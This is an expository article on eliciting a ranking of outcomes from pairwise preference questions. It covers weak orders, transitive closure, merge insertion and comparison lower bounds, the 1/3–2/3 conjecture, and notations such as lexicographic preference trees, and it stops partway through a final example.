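# Eliciting a complete preference ordering from pairwise comparisons

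## Preferences as relations on a finite set

Preference elicitation means working out what a person prefers from their answers to questions. Economists, psychologists and operations researchers use it, usually to inform a decision. One simple method uses pairwise questions, in which the decision maker sees two outcomes and says which is better. Fuller versions also let her reply that the two are equally good or that she cannot compare them. From these replies, an analyst tries to reconstruct a ranking of the outcomes and, where possible, an ordering of how strong the preferences between them are. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) presents procedures designed to recover both with as few questions as possible.

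The things to compare are consequences: the finitely many outcomes to which the decision maker's choices could lead. Jansen and colleagues warn against confusing them with the options she chooses between. Take a job seeker whose search can end in four ways:

- a: a permanent post near home
- b: a permanent post abroad
- c: a temporary post
- d: no post

Applying to a firm abroad is an option whose outcome is uncertain, while getting the permanent post abroad is a consequence. The job seeker compares the four consequences without using probabilities and ranks them in the order a, b, c, d.

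### Reading preferences off a set of pairs

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire covering every pair of alternatives, which she need never fill in or even think about. For each pair x and y, she would choose one of three answers: she prefers x, she prefers y, or she regards them as equally desirable. She cannot answer that she likes x much better than y, so the model leaves out how strongly she prefers one to the other.

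A binary relation, which is a set of ordered pairs, can store the answers. For example, "smaller than" is a relation on the numbers that contains the pair (3, 5) but not (7, 1). For preferences, the convenient relation is "at least as good as", written R, which contains the pair (x, y) whenever the decision maker finds x at least as good as y. The pairs (a, b) and (b, a) therefore represent opposite comparisons. Four consequences form sixteen ordered pairs, and the job seeker's R contains ten of them: (a, b), (a, c), (a, d), (b, c), (b, d), (c, d), and the four pairs that match a consequence with itself.

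"At least as good as" is a useful basic notion because this one relation can represent every possible answer, even when the questions are about which item is better. In *Introduction to topics on preference modelling*, Bouyssou and Vincke ask whether x is at least as good as y and whether y is at least as good as x, allowing only yes or no each time, which gives four cases.

| (x, y) in R? | (y, x) in R? | Meaning |
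|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x |
| no | yes | strict preference for y |
| yes | yes | indifference: x and y are equally good |
| no | no | incomparability: no judgement between x and y |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because the decision maker names no winner in either. But indifference is a judgement that the two options are equally good, and it constrains her other preferences. Suppose the job seeker finds the post abroad and the temporary post equally good, and the firm abroad then raises its salary a little. She prefers the post with the raise to the same post without it, so if her preferences are consistent, she must also prefer it to the temporary post. If she could not compare the two posts in the first place, she may still be unable to compare them after the raise.

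An answer of "I cannot compare them" adds no pair to R, so R alone does not distinguish it from a question that has not been asked yet. Jansen and colleagues therefore keep a separate list of the pairs that the decision maker has declared incomparable, to avoid asking about them again.

### Completeness, transitivity and closure

A relation is complete if, for any x and y, it contains (x, y) or (y, x) or both. Since x and y can be the same consequence, a complete relation also contains (a, a), (b, b) and so on. Questionnaires don't ask about these pairs, which are included by convention. The job seeker's relation is complete. It would be incomplete if she judged only by salary and closeness to home, and counted x at least as good as y only if it did at least as well on both. From best to worst, the outcomes are a, b, c, d by salary and a, c, b, d by closeness. The two criteria disagree about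 b and c, so the relation would contain neither (b, c) nor (c, b), although every other pair of outcomes would still be comparable.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it contains (x, y) and (y, z), it also contains (x, z). The job seeker prefers the local post to the one abroad and the one abroad to the temporary post, and, as transitivity requires, she prefers the local post to the temporary one. A majority rule can violate transitivity. If she ranks the three kinds of post by stability (a, then b, then c), by novelty (b, c, a) and by how easily she could leave (c, a, b), and prefers whichever of two posts ranks higher on at least two criteria, then she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Her preferences form a cycle even though each criterion alone ranks the posts consistently. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

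The best-known argument against having cyclic preferences is the money pump. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, and will pay ten cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She starts with the red stamp and pays to swap it for the green one, then green for blue, then blue for red. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she can rank combinations of money and stamps, and that each swap is worth some positive sum to her however much she has already paid. Someone whose preferences violate the second assumption can stop paying after a round or two and still have cyclic preferences. Bouyssou and Vincke think money pump arguments have less stable foundations than most people suppose. Whether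 or not a cycle is irrational, it is a problem for an analyst who wants a ranking, because it has no best or worst item.

Transitivity also lets us infer preferences that nobody asked about. The transitive closure of a set of preferences consists of those preferences and all that follow from them by transitivity, so it contains (x, y) whenever a finite chain of recorded preferences leads from x to y. Suppose the job seeker says only that she prefers a to b, b to c and c to d. The closure adds a over c, b over d and, by a chain of three steps, a over d, so her three answers determine her preferences on all six pairs.

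But the closure can yield too little or too much. From "a over b" and "a over c" it yields nothing new, because no chain connects b with c. If her answers form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, chains run from each of the three to every other, so the closure contains all the pairs among them. According to the table above, that means she is indifferent between all three, although she expressed a strict preference every time.

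A ranking is a complete and transitive relation, with ties allowed; much of the literature calls it a weak order. It sorts the consequences into groups of ties, and every member of a higher group is preferred to every member of a lower one. Few of the possible sets of answers form a ranking. Four consequences make six pairwise questions, and with four possible answers to each there are 4,096 sets of answers. In 729 of these the decision maker never says that she cannot compare two consequences, and only 75 of those 729 are rankings.

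### Ordinal numbers and when they exist

Numbers make a ranking easier to handle. A utility function u for R gives each consequence a number such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when (x, y) is in R. For the job seeker, the numbers for a, b, c, d could be 4, 3, 2, 1, or 100, 3, 2, 1, or 5, −1, −2, −17. Any strictly increasing relabelling, meaning one that always sends a larger number to a larger number, preserves the ranking, and any two utility functions for the same ranking differ only by such a relabelling. The numbers are therefore called "ordinal", meaning that only their order carries information.

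Arithmetic on ordinal numbers is therefore unsafe. If a, b, c and d are assigned 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average of a and d is 2.5, which is less than b's 3. If a is assigned 100 instead, the average is 50.5, which is more than 3. Both sets of numbers fit her answers, so we cannot tell from her answers whether b is better or worse than "halfway between" a and d. To compare the sizes of gaps, we need a further relation, the strength relation, which compares one improvement with another.

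A relation R on a finite set has an ordinal utility function if and only if R is complete and transitive.

For one half of the proof, suppose that some u represents R. For any x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), so R is complete. If u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z), so R is transitive.

For the other half, let R be complete and transitive, and let u(x) be the number of consequences that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. Two cases show that u represents R.

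- Suppose (x, y) is in R. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. So x has at least as many consequences to its credit as y, and u(x) ≥ u(y).
- Suppose (x, y) is not in R. By completeness (y, x) is in R, so the case just treated, with x and y exchanged, tells us that y is at least as good as everything x is at least as good as. In addition y is at least as good as y, while x is not. So y has at least one more to its credit, and u(y) > u(x).

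Hence u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when (x, y) is in R, and the proof is complete.

Counting for the job seeker gives 4, 3, 2, 1. If she were indifferent between b and c, it would give 4, 3, 3, 1. Osborne and Rubinstein use a different method to prove that u exists. They number the worst consequences 1 and remove them, number the worst of the rest 2 and remove them, and so on until none are left. With b and c tied, their method gives 3, 2, 2, 1. The numbers differ but the ranking is the same, as it should be for an ordinal scale. According to Bouyssou and Vincke, the theorem also holds for countably infinite sets, but larger sets need extra conditions.

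The count can produce false ties when transitivity or completeness fails. In the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, each post is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2 and look tied. In the example with salary and closeness to home, the scores are 4, 2, 2, 1, and b and c look tied although the job seeker has made no judgement between them. Because the count still gives every post a score in these cases, an analyst has to check completeness and transitivity in the relation itself before computing scores.

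### Doubts about completeness and about ties

Completeness is the easier of the two conditions to doubt, since people often say that they cannot choose. Sometimes they lack only information or thought, and supplying it would lead to one definite answer. Sometimes further thought could lead to any of several answers. And sometimes no amount of thought helps, because they cannot put the advantages on a common footing. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. More questioning helps in the first situation and is useless in the last, yet an analyst who hears only "I can't compare them" may not know which one she is facing. Bouyssou and Vincke report that incomparability is frequent in practical work with decision makers. If a form does not offer it as an answer,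 respondents will tick something else, and the analyst will be unable to tell that answer from a real preference. Jansen and colleagues accordingly do not require their preference relation to be complete. A good deal of structure remains without completeness. Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke point out in *Preference Modelling* that every transitive relation on a finite set that contains the pairs (x, x) is what a finite number of complete rankings have in common. One can therefore always read incomparability as disagreement between several complete rankings, as with the job seeker torn between salary and closeness to home. A function can still give the better of two comparable posts the higher number, but a higher number no longer proves that she prefers that post.

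The most influential doubt about transitivity concerns ties. Suppose a person who dislikes sugar is given 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. She cannot taste a single grain, so she calls any two neighbouring cups equally good, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, took up the objection that people do not discriminate utility as finely as transitive indifference requires. He proposed the semiorder, which adds a threshold to the utility function. The person prefers x to y only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than some fixed amount q, and is indifferent if the two utilities lie within q of each other. With q = 1 and utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the middle consequence ties with both of the others, but the top one is preferred to the bottom one.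 Strict preference remains transitive, since two gaps that each exceed q add up to one that does, but indifference does not. If an analyst asked only about the 999 neighbouring pairs of cups, the answer would be "equally good" every time, and the transitive closure would put all 1,000 cups in a single tie. Asking directly about the first and last cups would reveal the error. A preference inferred through a chain of ties therefore deserves less trust than one inferred through a chain of strict preferences, especially when the chain of ties is long.

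## Finding the ranking from pairwise answers

The most direct way to find a ranking is to ask about every pair. Each of n consequences can be compared with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 questions. That is 6 for the job seeker's four outcomes, 45 for ten consequences and 190 for twenty. After a few answers, many of the remaining questions become unnecessary, but which ones depends on the answers. Suppose an analyst prints the whole form in advance and leaves out the question about x and y. If two respondents have the same ranking except that one puts x immediately above y and the other puts y immediately above x, they will answer every printed question the same way, and the analyst cannot tell their rankings apart. Any two consequences could be neighbours in somebody's ranking, so a printed form for ten consequences needs all 45 questions. An analyst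 who wants to ask fewer has to choose each question after hearing the earlier answers.

### Skipping questions whose answers follow

One saving is to skip any question whose answer already follows by transitivity. Jansen and colleagues do this in their Algorithm 1, which also times the answers to learn about preference strength. Without the timing, the analyst only has to maintain two sets of ordered pairs. R1 holds the preferences and starts with just the pairs that match a consequence with itself. C holds the pairs that the decision maker cannot compare, and it starts empty. The analyst then repeats these steps:

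1. Stop if every two consequences appear together in R1 (in at least one order) or in C.
2. Otherwise draw at random two consequences that appear together in neither set, and ask about them.
3. If the decision maker prefers x to y, add (x, y) to R1. If she finds them equally good, add both (x, y) and (y, x). In either case, replace R1 by its transitive closure.
4. If she cannot compare x and y, add both (x, y) and (y, x) to C and leave R1 as it is.

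Here is one run for the job seeker, whose ranking is a, b, c, d.

| Pair drawn | Her answer | What follows | Pairs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | a | nothing | a and b, a and d, b and c, b and d, c and d |
| c and d | c | a over d | a and b, b and c, b and d |
| b and c | b | b over d | a and b |
| a and b | a | nothing | none |

Four questions settle all six pairs. If she had called b and c equally good at the third question, the chain from a to c to b would have settled a and b too, and the run would have ended after three questions. If she had been unable to compare b and c, the analyst could have inferred nothing from that answer and would still have had to ask about a and b and about b and d, making five questions in all.

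R1 matches her preferences exactly if they are transitive. Otherwise it can't, because it is transitive by construction. The skipped questions may be the ones that would have revealed a cycle.

How many questions the analyst saves depends on the order in which she draws the pairs. A chain can connect two consequences only through smaller steps, so the job seeker must always compare neighbours in the ranking directly, which takes at least three questions. She answers exactly three if a and b, b and c, and c and d come first. But if the analyst draws a and d, then a and c, b and d, a and b, c and d, and finally b and c, the job seeker answers all six, because the smaller steps always come too late. With random draws the average is 4.85. The pairs a and c, and b and d, each come up two times in three, since the analyst skips them only when both of the smaller steps come first. The pair a and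 d comes up 31 times in 60. For ten consequences, the number of questions ranges from 9 to 45. Closure therefore guarantees a saving only if the analyst also picks the questions in a good order.

### Ranking as sorting

In computer science, finding a good order for the questions is called sorting. In its usual form, every comparison has one of two results, and the results never form a cycle. This form fits a decision maker who has a strict ranking and can always say which of two consequences she prefers.

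Binary insertion builds the ranking one consequence at a time. The analyst compares the new consequence with the middle one of those already ranked, which rules out about half of the places it could go, and repeats this with the remaining half until one place is left. If the job seeker has already ranked a, c and d in that order, the analyst can place b with two questions, learning that she prefers b to c and a to b. A list of k consequences has k + 1 places for a new one, and q questions can distinguish at most 2^q places. The second consequence therefore takes one question, the third and fourth take two each, the fifth to eighth three each, and the ninth and tenth four each, which makes 25 for ten consequences. The analyst only has to ask the questions. A computer also has to move about half of the list to make room for each new item, so OpenDSA, an online algorithms textbook, considers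 the method impractical for general-purpose sorting.

Binary insertion still wastes some questions. For example, placing the third consequence can take two questions, which are enough to distinguish four places, but there are only three possible places. An insertion makes full use of its questions when the existing list has 1, 3, 7 or 15 members. In 1959 Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published merge insertion, a method that arranges for this to happen as often as possible. For ten consequences it works as follows.

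1. Divide the ten into five pairs and ask about each pair. This takes 5 questions.
2. Rank the five winners by the same method, which takes 7 questions. Call them w1 to w5, from worst to best, and let l1 be the consequence that lost to w1, l2 the one that lost to w2, and so on.
3. Put l1 below w1. This needs no question, because l1 lost to w1 and w1 is the worst of the winners.
4. Insert l3. It lies below w3, so the analyst need only compare it with l1, w1 and w2, a list of three. Then insert l2, which lies below w2 and has at most l1, w1 and l3 to compete with. Each takes 2 questions.
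5. Insert l5 and then l4. Each has at most seven competitors and takes at most 3 questions.

The total is 5 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 22. Ranking the five winners takes 7 questions by the same steps, with two for two pairs, one for the winners of those pairs, and two each for inserting the consequence left over and the remaining loser. The order of insertion matters because if the analyst inserted l2 before l3, l2 would still take two questions, but l3 could take three, since it would go into a list of four (l1, l2, w1 and w2) with five possible places. *QuickXsort* (2018) sets out the general order, in which l3 and l2 are followed by l5 and l4, then l11 down to l6. The groups start at 3, 5, 11, 21 and so on, and the group whose members take up to k questions each starts at (2^(k+1) + (−1)^k)/3.

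The table shows the most questions each method can need. The merge insertion counts are from *Sorting numbers*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). No method can have a worst case below the number in the last column.

| Consequences | Every pair | Binary insertion | Merge insertion | Information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
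| 10 | 45 | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| 12 | 66 | 33 | 30 | 29 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 | 46 | 45 |
| 20 | 190 | 69 | 62 | 62 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 237 | 219 | 215 |

### The smallest possible number of questions

Ten consequences have 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings, any of which could be the right one at the start. Each question divides the rankings still possible into two groups, one for each answer. The answer may leave the larger group, so in the worst case a question eliminates at most half. In that case, 21 questions reduce the number of rankings by a factor of at most 2,097,152, which isn't enough to get from 3,628,800 to one. Some decision makers must therefore answer at least 22 questions, and since merge insertion never takes more, 22 is the optimum for ten consequences. For n consequences, the same argument gives the information bound, log2(n!) rounded up.

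The average cannot be much lower. Even if every question split the remaining rankings as evenly as possible, 565,504 rankings would take 21 questions and the rest 22, for an average of 21.84. Stober and Weiß (2019), in *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion*, computed merge insertion's exact average for up to 148 items.

For some numbers of items, no method reaches the information bound. Twelve items have fewer than 2^29 orders, yet Mark Wells showed by exhaustive computer search in the 1960s that 29 comparisons are not enough to sort them. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, proved that sixteen items need 46 comparisons, seventeen need 50 and eighteen need 54. The result for sixteen disproved Donald Knuth's conjecture that 45 would be enough, even though 45 two-way answers can form about 1.7 times as many sequences as there are orders of sixteen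 items. Stober and Weiß's program searches through the partial orders that a series of answers can produce, and discards one as soon as more than 2^r rankings fit it with only r questions left. It also works backwards from finished rankings, which for thirteen items reduces the search from about two million partial orders to about 255,000.

With these results, the optimal number of comparisons is known for every n up to 22, and merge insertion attains it in each case. For 23 items, the lower bound is 75 and merge insertion takes 76, but as of late 2026 nobody seems to have determined which is optimal. For 28 items, Stober and Weiß proved that at least 99 comparisons are necessary, while merge insertion takes 101. Merge insertion is not optimal for every n. Others found a better method for 47 items, and whether one exists for any smaller number is an open question.

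Researchers are still settling small cases of selection, the related problem of finding only the item at a given position. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) resolved a case for which earlier work had placed the number of comparisons needed between 28 and 30. Two classical results are useful if the decision maker needs only a choice rather than a full ranking. Finding the best of n items takes n − 1 comparisons, which is 9 for ten items. Finding the second best takes n − 2 + log2(n), with the logarithm rounded up, which is 12 for ten items.

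### The answer "equally good"

Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings of ten consequences to 102,247,563, about 28 times the number of strict rankings, but finding the ranking still takes at most 22 questions.

The worst-case number of questions can't be less than 22, because a decision maker with a strict ranking never answers "equally good". Each question still has only two possible answers for her, so the counting argument applies unchanged.

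It can't be more than 22, because the analyst can use merge insertion and treat each "equally good" as a preference for the consequence that comes first in the alphabet, while noting the tie. The answers are then those of someone with a strict ranking, so at most 22 questions put all ten consequences in order. Any two neighbours in that order must have been compared directly, for the reason given for the printed form, so the analyst can use the notes to mark every tie.

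Counting rankings with ties directly gives a weaker bound of 17 questions. Seventeen questions with three possible answers each have 129,140,163 sequences of answers, enough to give each of the 102,247,563 rankings its own. The bound of 22 comes from people who never use the third answer. If the analyst instead asks "Is x at least as good as y?" and accepts only yes or no, 26 questions have 67,108,864 sequences of answers, which is fewer than the number of rankings, so the worst case is at least 27 questions.

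In practice, ties often reduce the number of questions. If someone finds all ten consequences equally good, the closure method takes exactly nine questions, whichever pairs the analyst draws, because each answer merges two groups of tied consequences. This assumes that indifference is transitive, which the coffee cup example gives us reason to doubt.

### The answer "I cannot compare them"

Incomparability requires more comparisons because it isn't transitive. If x and y are incomparable, and y and z are incomparable, x and z may or may not be. For example, the job seeker may be unable to compare the temporary post with the post abroad, before or after the raise, but she still prefers the post with the raise to the one without.

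Now suppose she has answered 44 of the 45 questions about ten consequences, and each time has said "I cannot compare them." She may be unable to compare the last two either, or she may prefer one of them, since a relation with just one strict preference is transitive. Her answers so far are consistent with both possibilities, so the analyst has to ask the 45th question. The same argument works whichever pair comes last, so no choice of questions avoids this.

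When she can compare some of the consequences, however, transitivity allows an inference that Algorithm 1 leaves out. Suppose she prefers a to b and c to d, and cannot compare a with d or c with b. If b were at least as good as d, then a would be too, which contradicts what she said. If d were at least as good as b, then c would be too, again a contradiction. So b and d are incomparable, and the analyst needn't ask about them. Jansen and colleagues add a pair to C only after the decision maker has answered a question about it, so their procedure would still ask about b and d.

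The difference can be large. Suppose the decision maker strictly ranks ten consequences within two groups of five but can compare nothing across the groups. Algorithm 1 requires a question about each of the 25 cross-group pairs. Once the analyst has the two rankings, two questions are enough to establish that no cross-group pair is comparable. The first compares the best of the first group with the worst of the second. If these are incomparable, nothing in the first group can be at least as good as anything in the second, since otherwise, by transitivity, the best of the first would be at least as good as the worst of the second. The second question compares the best of the second group with the worst of the first, and rules out preferences in the opposite direction.

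### Choosing the question that splits the possibilities evenly

Insertion methods start with no known preferences, but an analyst often already has some, perhaps from an earlier interview or because they are obvious. Based on the counting argument, a reasonable question to ask next is the one that comes closest to splitting the strict rankings that fit the answers so far equally between its two possible replies.

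Suppose the job seeker has said she prefers a to b and c to d. Six rankings fit these answers: a b c d, a c b d, a c d b, c a b d, c a d b and c d a b.

| Question | Rankings with the first on top | Rankings with the second on top |
|---|---|---|
| a or c | 3 | 3 |
| b or d | 3 | 3 |
| a or d | 5 | 1 |
| c or b | 5 | 1 |

The analyst should ask about a and c, or about b and d, because either answer leaves three rankings. The likely answer to a bad question, such as a or d, leaves five. If the job seeker prefers a to c, the remaining rankings are a b c d, a c b d and a c d b. Three rankings can't be split evenly, so asking about b and c leaves one if she prefers b and two if she prefers c. She therefore answers four or five questions in total.

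Merge insertion begins in the same way. For ten consequences, its first eight questions each split the possible rankings exactly in half, because by symmetry neither answer is favoured. That leaves 14,175 rankings, an odd number, so the ninth question cannot split them in half. The remaining fourteen questions can distinguish at most 16,384 rankings, so the later splits must be nearly even.

According to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, whenever the answers so far leave more than one possible ranking, some pair x and y splits the remaining rankings reasonably evenly, with x above y in at least a third and at most two thirds of them. The job seeker's last step, where b still has to be placed relative to c and d, shows that the one-third bound cannot be raised. Kislitsyn, Fredman and Linial each proposed the conjecture while studying how to sort items when some comparisons are already known.

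No one has proved the conjecture in general. In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved that there is always a pair with a share between 3/11, about 0.273, and 8/11. In 1995 Brightwell, Felsner and Trotter raised the lower figure to (5 − √5)/10, about 0.276. That bound remained the best until 2026, when Aires, Chan and colleagues, in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*, improved it by an amount they describe as microscopic.

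The title refers to why progress had stopped. The conjecture is false for infinite sets, and until 2026 no general proof technique could distinguish a large finite set from an infinite one. The standard example is an endless row of items in which the order of any two is known unless they are immediate neighbours. Every open question then splits the possible rankings about 28 to 72, which is exactly the 1995 bound. In a finite stretch of the row, the pairs near the ends split about 38 to 62. Aires and colleagues found a way to locate such more evenly split pairs by measuring how far an item's average position over all possible rankings is from its place in the order of those averages.

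The conjecture is settled for ten consequences, since Gupta's *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (2026) reports a check of every case with up to fourteen items. So there is always a question that eliminates at least a third of the remaining rankings, whatever the decision maker answers. From the start, this alone guarantees that 36 questions are enough for ten consequences, which is far worse than merge insertion's 22. But the guarantee also applies partway through, so if earlier answers have left 100 possible rankings, ten more questions are always enough. The splits are usually better than the guarantee. Kahn and Saks conjectured that the best available split approaches one half as the largest group of mutually uncompared consequences grows, and Aires proved it in 2026. Uneven splits are therefore mainly a problem when the uncompared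 groups are small, as they are near the end.

All of this treats the possible rankings as equally likely, which they seldom are. Most job seekers, for example, would prefer a permanent post near home to no post at all. If the analyst has the rankings of earlier respondents, the natural adjustment is to weight each possible ranking by how often it occurred and look for the question that comes closest to dividing the total weight in half. Jansen and colleagues also use earlier respondents' data, but they suggest the opposite as a simple rule, which is to ask about the pair on which the largest proportion of those respondents agreed. Their aim is to reach a decision early, and they also propose more advanced methods of prediction. The simple rule looks like a poor choice for recovering a full ranking, however. If 95 per cent of earlier respondents preferred a to d, the analyst learns very little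 from hearing it again. Agreement is also likely to be greatest about consequences that are far apart in the ranking, so the rule would tend to start with a and d and leave the neighbours until last, which is the order that forced the job seeker to answer all six questions.

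## Ways of writing a ranking down

Once the job seeker has answered enough questions, the analyst can write down her ranking in any of four common ways. Suppose she likes the permanent post near home (a) best, the post abroad (b) and the temporary post (c) equally, and having no post (d) least.

| Form | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Set of ordered pairs | (a, a), (a, b), (a, c), (a, d), (b, b), (b, c), (b, d), (c, b), (c, c), (c, d), (d, d) |
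| 0/1 table | rows 1111, 0111, 0111, 0001 |
| List with ties marked | a, {b, c}, d |
| Rank numbers | a 1, b 2, c 2, d 3 |

All four contain the same information, and the analyst can convert any of them into any other.

### Pairs and tables

The set of pairs is the most flexible form. The analyst can add each answer as it comes, and unlike a list, the set can have gaps and cycles. But it is hard to read, and a strict ranking of ten consequences takes 55 pairs.

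The 0/1 table arranges the same pairs in a grid. The cell in row x and column y is 1 if x is at least as good as y, and 0 otherwise.

| | a | b | c | d | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To compare two consequences, the analyst looks at two cells. Row a has a 1 in column d and row d has a 0 in column a, so the decision maker prefers a to d. If the consequences are in ranking order, every 1 below the diagonal marks a tie, and the ties of a ranking fill complete square blocks, like the block for b and c. Luce's person with a threshold, who ties x with y and y with z but prefers x to z, produces a block with a corner missing, so intransitive indifference is easy to spot in the table.

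The meaning of a 0 depends on the table. In the table above, the 0 in row d and column a means that a is strictly better than d, but in an unfinished table it may mean only that nobody has asked about that pair. Some statisticians use a different table, described in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026), with 1 where the row's item ranks ahead, −1 where it ranks behind, and 0 where the two are tied. A reader who mistakes this table for the one above will read its ties as defeats.

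### Lists and rank numbers

To turn the table into a list, the analyst adds up each row, sorts the items by total, and groups items with equal totals. She then numbers the groups from the top to get the rank numbers. To convert the ranks back to pairs, she includes (x, y) whenever x's rank number is no larger than y's. Sorting by row totals is safe only when the relation is complete and transitive, since otherwise it can produce the false ties described earlier.

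Lists are short and easy to read, and they make rankings easy to count. Four consequences can form 24 lists with no ties, 36 with three groups, 14 with two groups and one with a single group, which add up to the 75 rankings mentioned earlier.

A list has no way to record that someone made no judgement. PrefLib, an online library of preference data, stores rankings as lists such as 1, {4, 3}, 2, with braces marking a tie. Its *Format Specification* keeps complete and incomplete lists in separate file types. In one file, from the 2002 leadership election of Debian, a free software project, nine voters ranked only alternative 3. Whoever prepared the file placed the unranked alternatives at the bottom as a tie, so the ranking appears as 3, {1, 2, 4}, which looks like a judgement that the other three are equally good.

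Romano and colleagues give a similar example, in which a respondent picks the three sources she trusts most out of seven. She has revealed twelve preferences, since she prefers each of the three to each of the other four, but she hasn't revealed how she would order those four. An analyst can treat the four as tied, or count only the twelve preferences. If she left the four out because she had never heard of them, it makes more sense to ignore every pair that involves one of them.

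Rank numbers let a computer compare any two consequences by comparing two numbers, but ties can be numbered in several ways. The job seeker's last consequence has rank 3 above because two groups are ahead of it. In a sports table it would have rank 4, because three consequences are ahead of it. Statisticians often give b and c the average of the places they share, which makes the ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.

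Readers can also easily confuse a list of item numbers with a list of ranks. In the Debian file, 100 voters have the list 3, 1, 2, 4, so their first choice is alternative 3, Bdale Garbee. A reader who mistakes these numbers for the ranks of alternatives 1 to 4 will conclude that their first choice is alternative 2, Raphael Hertzog.

People may also be tempted to do arithmetic with rank numbers, which is unsafe because the numbers are ordinal. Niall Fraser uses rank numbers in which higher is better and calls them payoffs. He points out in *Ordinal Preference Representations* (1994) that an outcome with a payoff of 4 is not twice as preferred as one with a payoff of 2.

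### Lexicographic order

All four forms list every consequence. When a ranking follows from a few priorities, it is often shorter to write down the priorities and apply lexicographic order, the rule that orders words in a dictionary. This rule compares two sequences of equal length by the first position at which they differ. Formally, x = (x₁, …, xₖ) ranks above y = (y₁, …, yₖ) if there is a position j such that xⱼ > yⱼ and xᵢ = yᵢ for every i < j. So (3, 1, 1) ranks above (2, 9, 9), which ranks above (2, 9, 8). Later entries only break ties, so they cannot make up for a deficit in an earlier one. We use the same rule later to compare sequences of strength labels.

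Lexicographic order always gives a ranking. Two sequences are either identical or have a first difference, so the order is complete. If x beats y at their first difference, position i, and y beats z at theirs, position j, then x and z first differ at the earlier of i and j, and x beats z there, so the order is also transitive.

On a finite set, the analyst can always replace a lexicographic ranking with a utility function. On an infinite set this may be impossible. Suppose someone compares bundles of two goods by the amount of the first and looks at the second only to break ties. Each amount of the first good would need its own interval of utility numbers, to leave room for different amounts of the second. These intervals can't overlap, so each would have to contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than possible amounts. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference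 theory*, credits this result to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954.

### Preference vectors and preference trees

Fraser's method applies lexicographic order to outcomes that several parties bring about together. As a teaching example, he uses a simple model of the talks that led to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), with four options:

- 1: Mexico opens its energy sector to foreign investment
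- 2: Mexico opens its financial sector to foreign investment
- 3: the United States invests in Mexico
- 4: the United States applies political pressure

Each party can take or leave each of its options, so there are 2⁴ = 16 outcomes. Fraser writes an outcome as a column of four digits, with a 1 for each option taken and a 0 for each option not taken. A preference vector is the list of all sixteen columns from best to worst, which takes 64 digits. A preference tree stores Mexico's ranking as four statements, where a minus sign means "not":

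3, −4, −1, −2

Mexico's ranking of sixteen outcomes can be written as four statements in order of priority: the United States invests, the United States applies no pressure, Mexico's energy sector stays closed, and Mexico's financial sector stays closed. The first statement splits the outcomes into two groups of eight, the second splits each group into two groups of four, and so on, like the branches of a tree. To work out the ranking, the analyst goes through the statements in order, writing a 1 for each one an outcome satisfies and a 0 for each one it doesn't, then sorts the outcomes lexicographically, with 1 before 0.

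| Place | Energy open (1) | Finance open (2) | US invests (3) | US pressure (4) | Result for 3, −4, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1111 |
| 2nd | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1110 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1101 |
| 4th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1100 |
| 5th | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1011 |

The results, read as binary numbers, count down from 15, so the analyst can find an outcome's place by subtracting its number from 16 instead of writing out the list. For example, if Mexico opens both sectors while the United States invests and applies pressure, only the first statement holds. The result is 1000, which is binary for 8, and 16 − 8 = 8, so the outcome comes eighth.

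This form suits only rankings with a very particular structure. There are 24 orders for four options and 16 ways to place the minus signs, so lists like Mexico's can describe 384 of the roughly 21 trillion strict rankings of sixteen outcomes.

The ranking Fraser gives the United States is not one of the 384. The United States wants to invest if Mexico opens its energy sector, but not otherwise, so neither 3 nor −3 describes its wishes. Its attitude to pressure depends in the same way on the financial sector. Fraser handles this with conditional statements, in which IFF means "if and only if":

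1, 2, 3 IFF 1, 4 IFF −2

The best outcome for the United States is that Mexico opens both sectors and the United States invests without applying pressure. If Mexico opens only its energy sector, the United States does best to invest and apply pressure.

Sometimes the order of importance changes from one branch to another. In a variant of Mexico's ranking, the statements after 3 are −4, −1, −2 if the United States invests and −1, −4, −2 if it doesn't, so the analyst has to store a separate list for each case. Computer scientists call these structures lexicographic preference trees, and *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) examines how hard it is to learn them from data.

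Other rankings need a compound statement. Fraser's example is:

1 & 2, 3, 4, −2, 1

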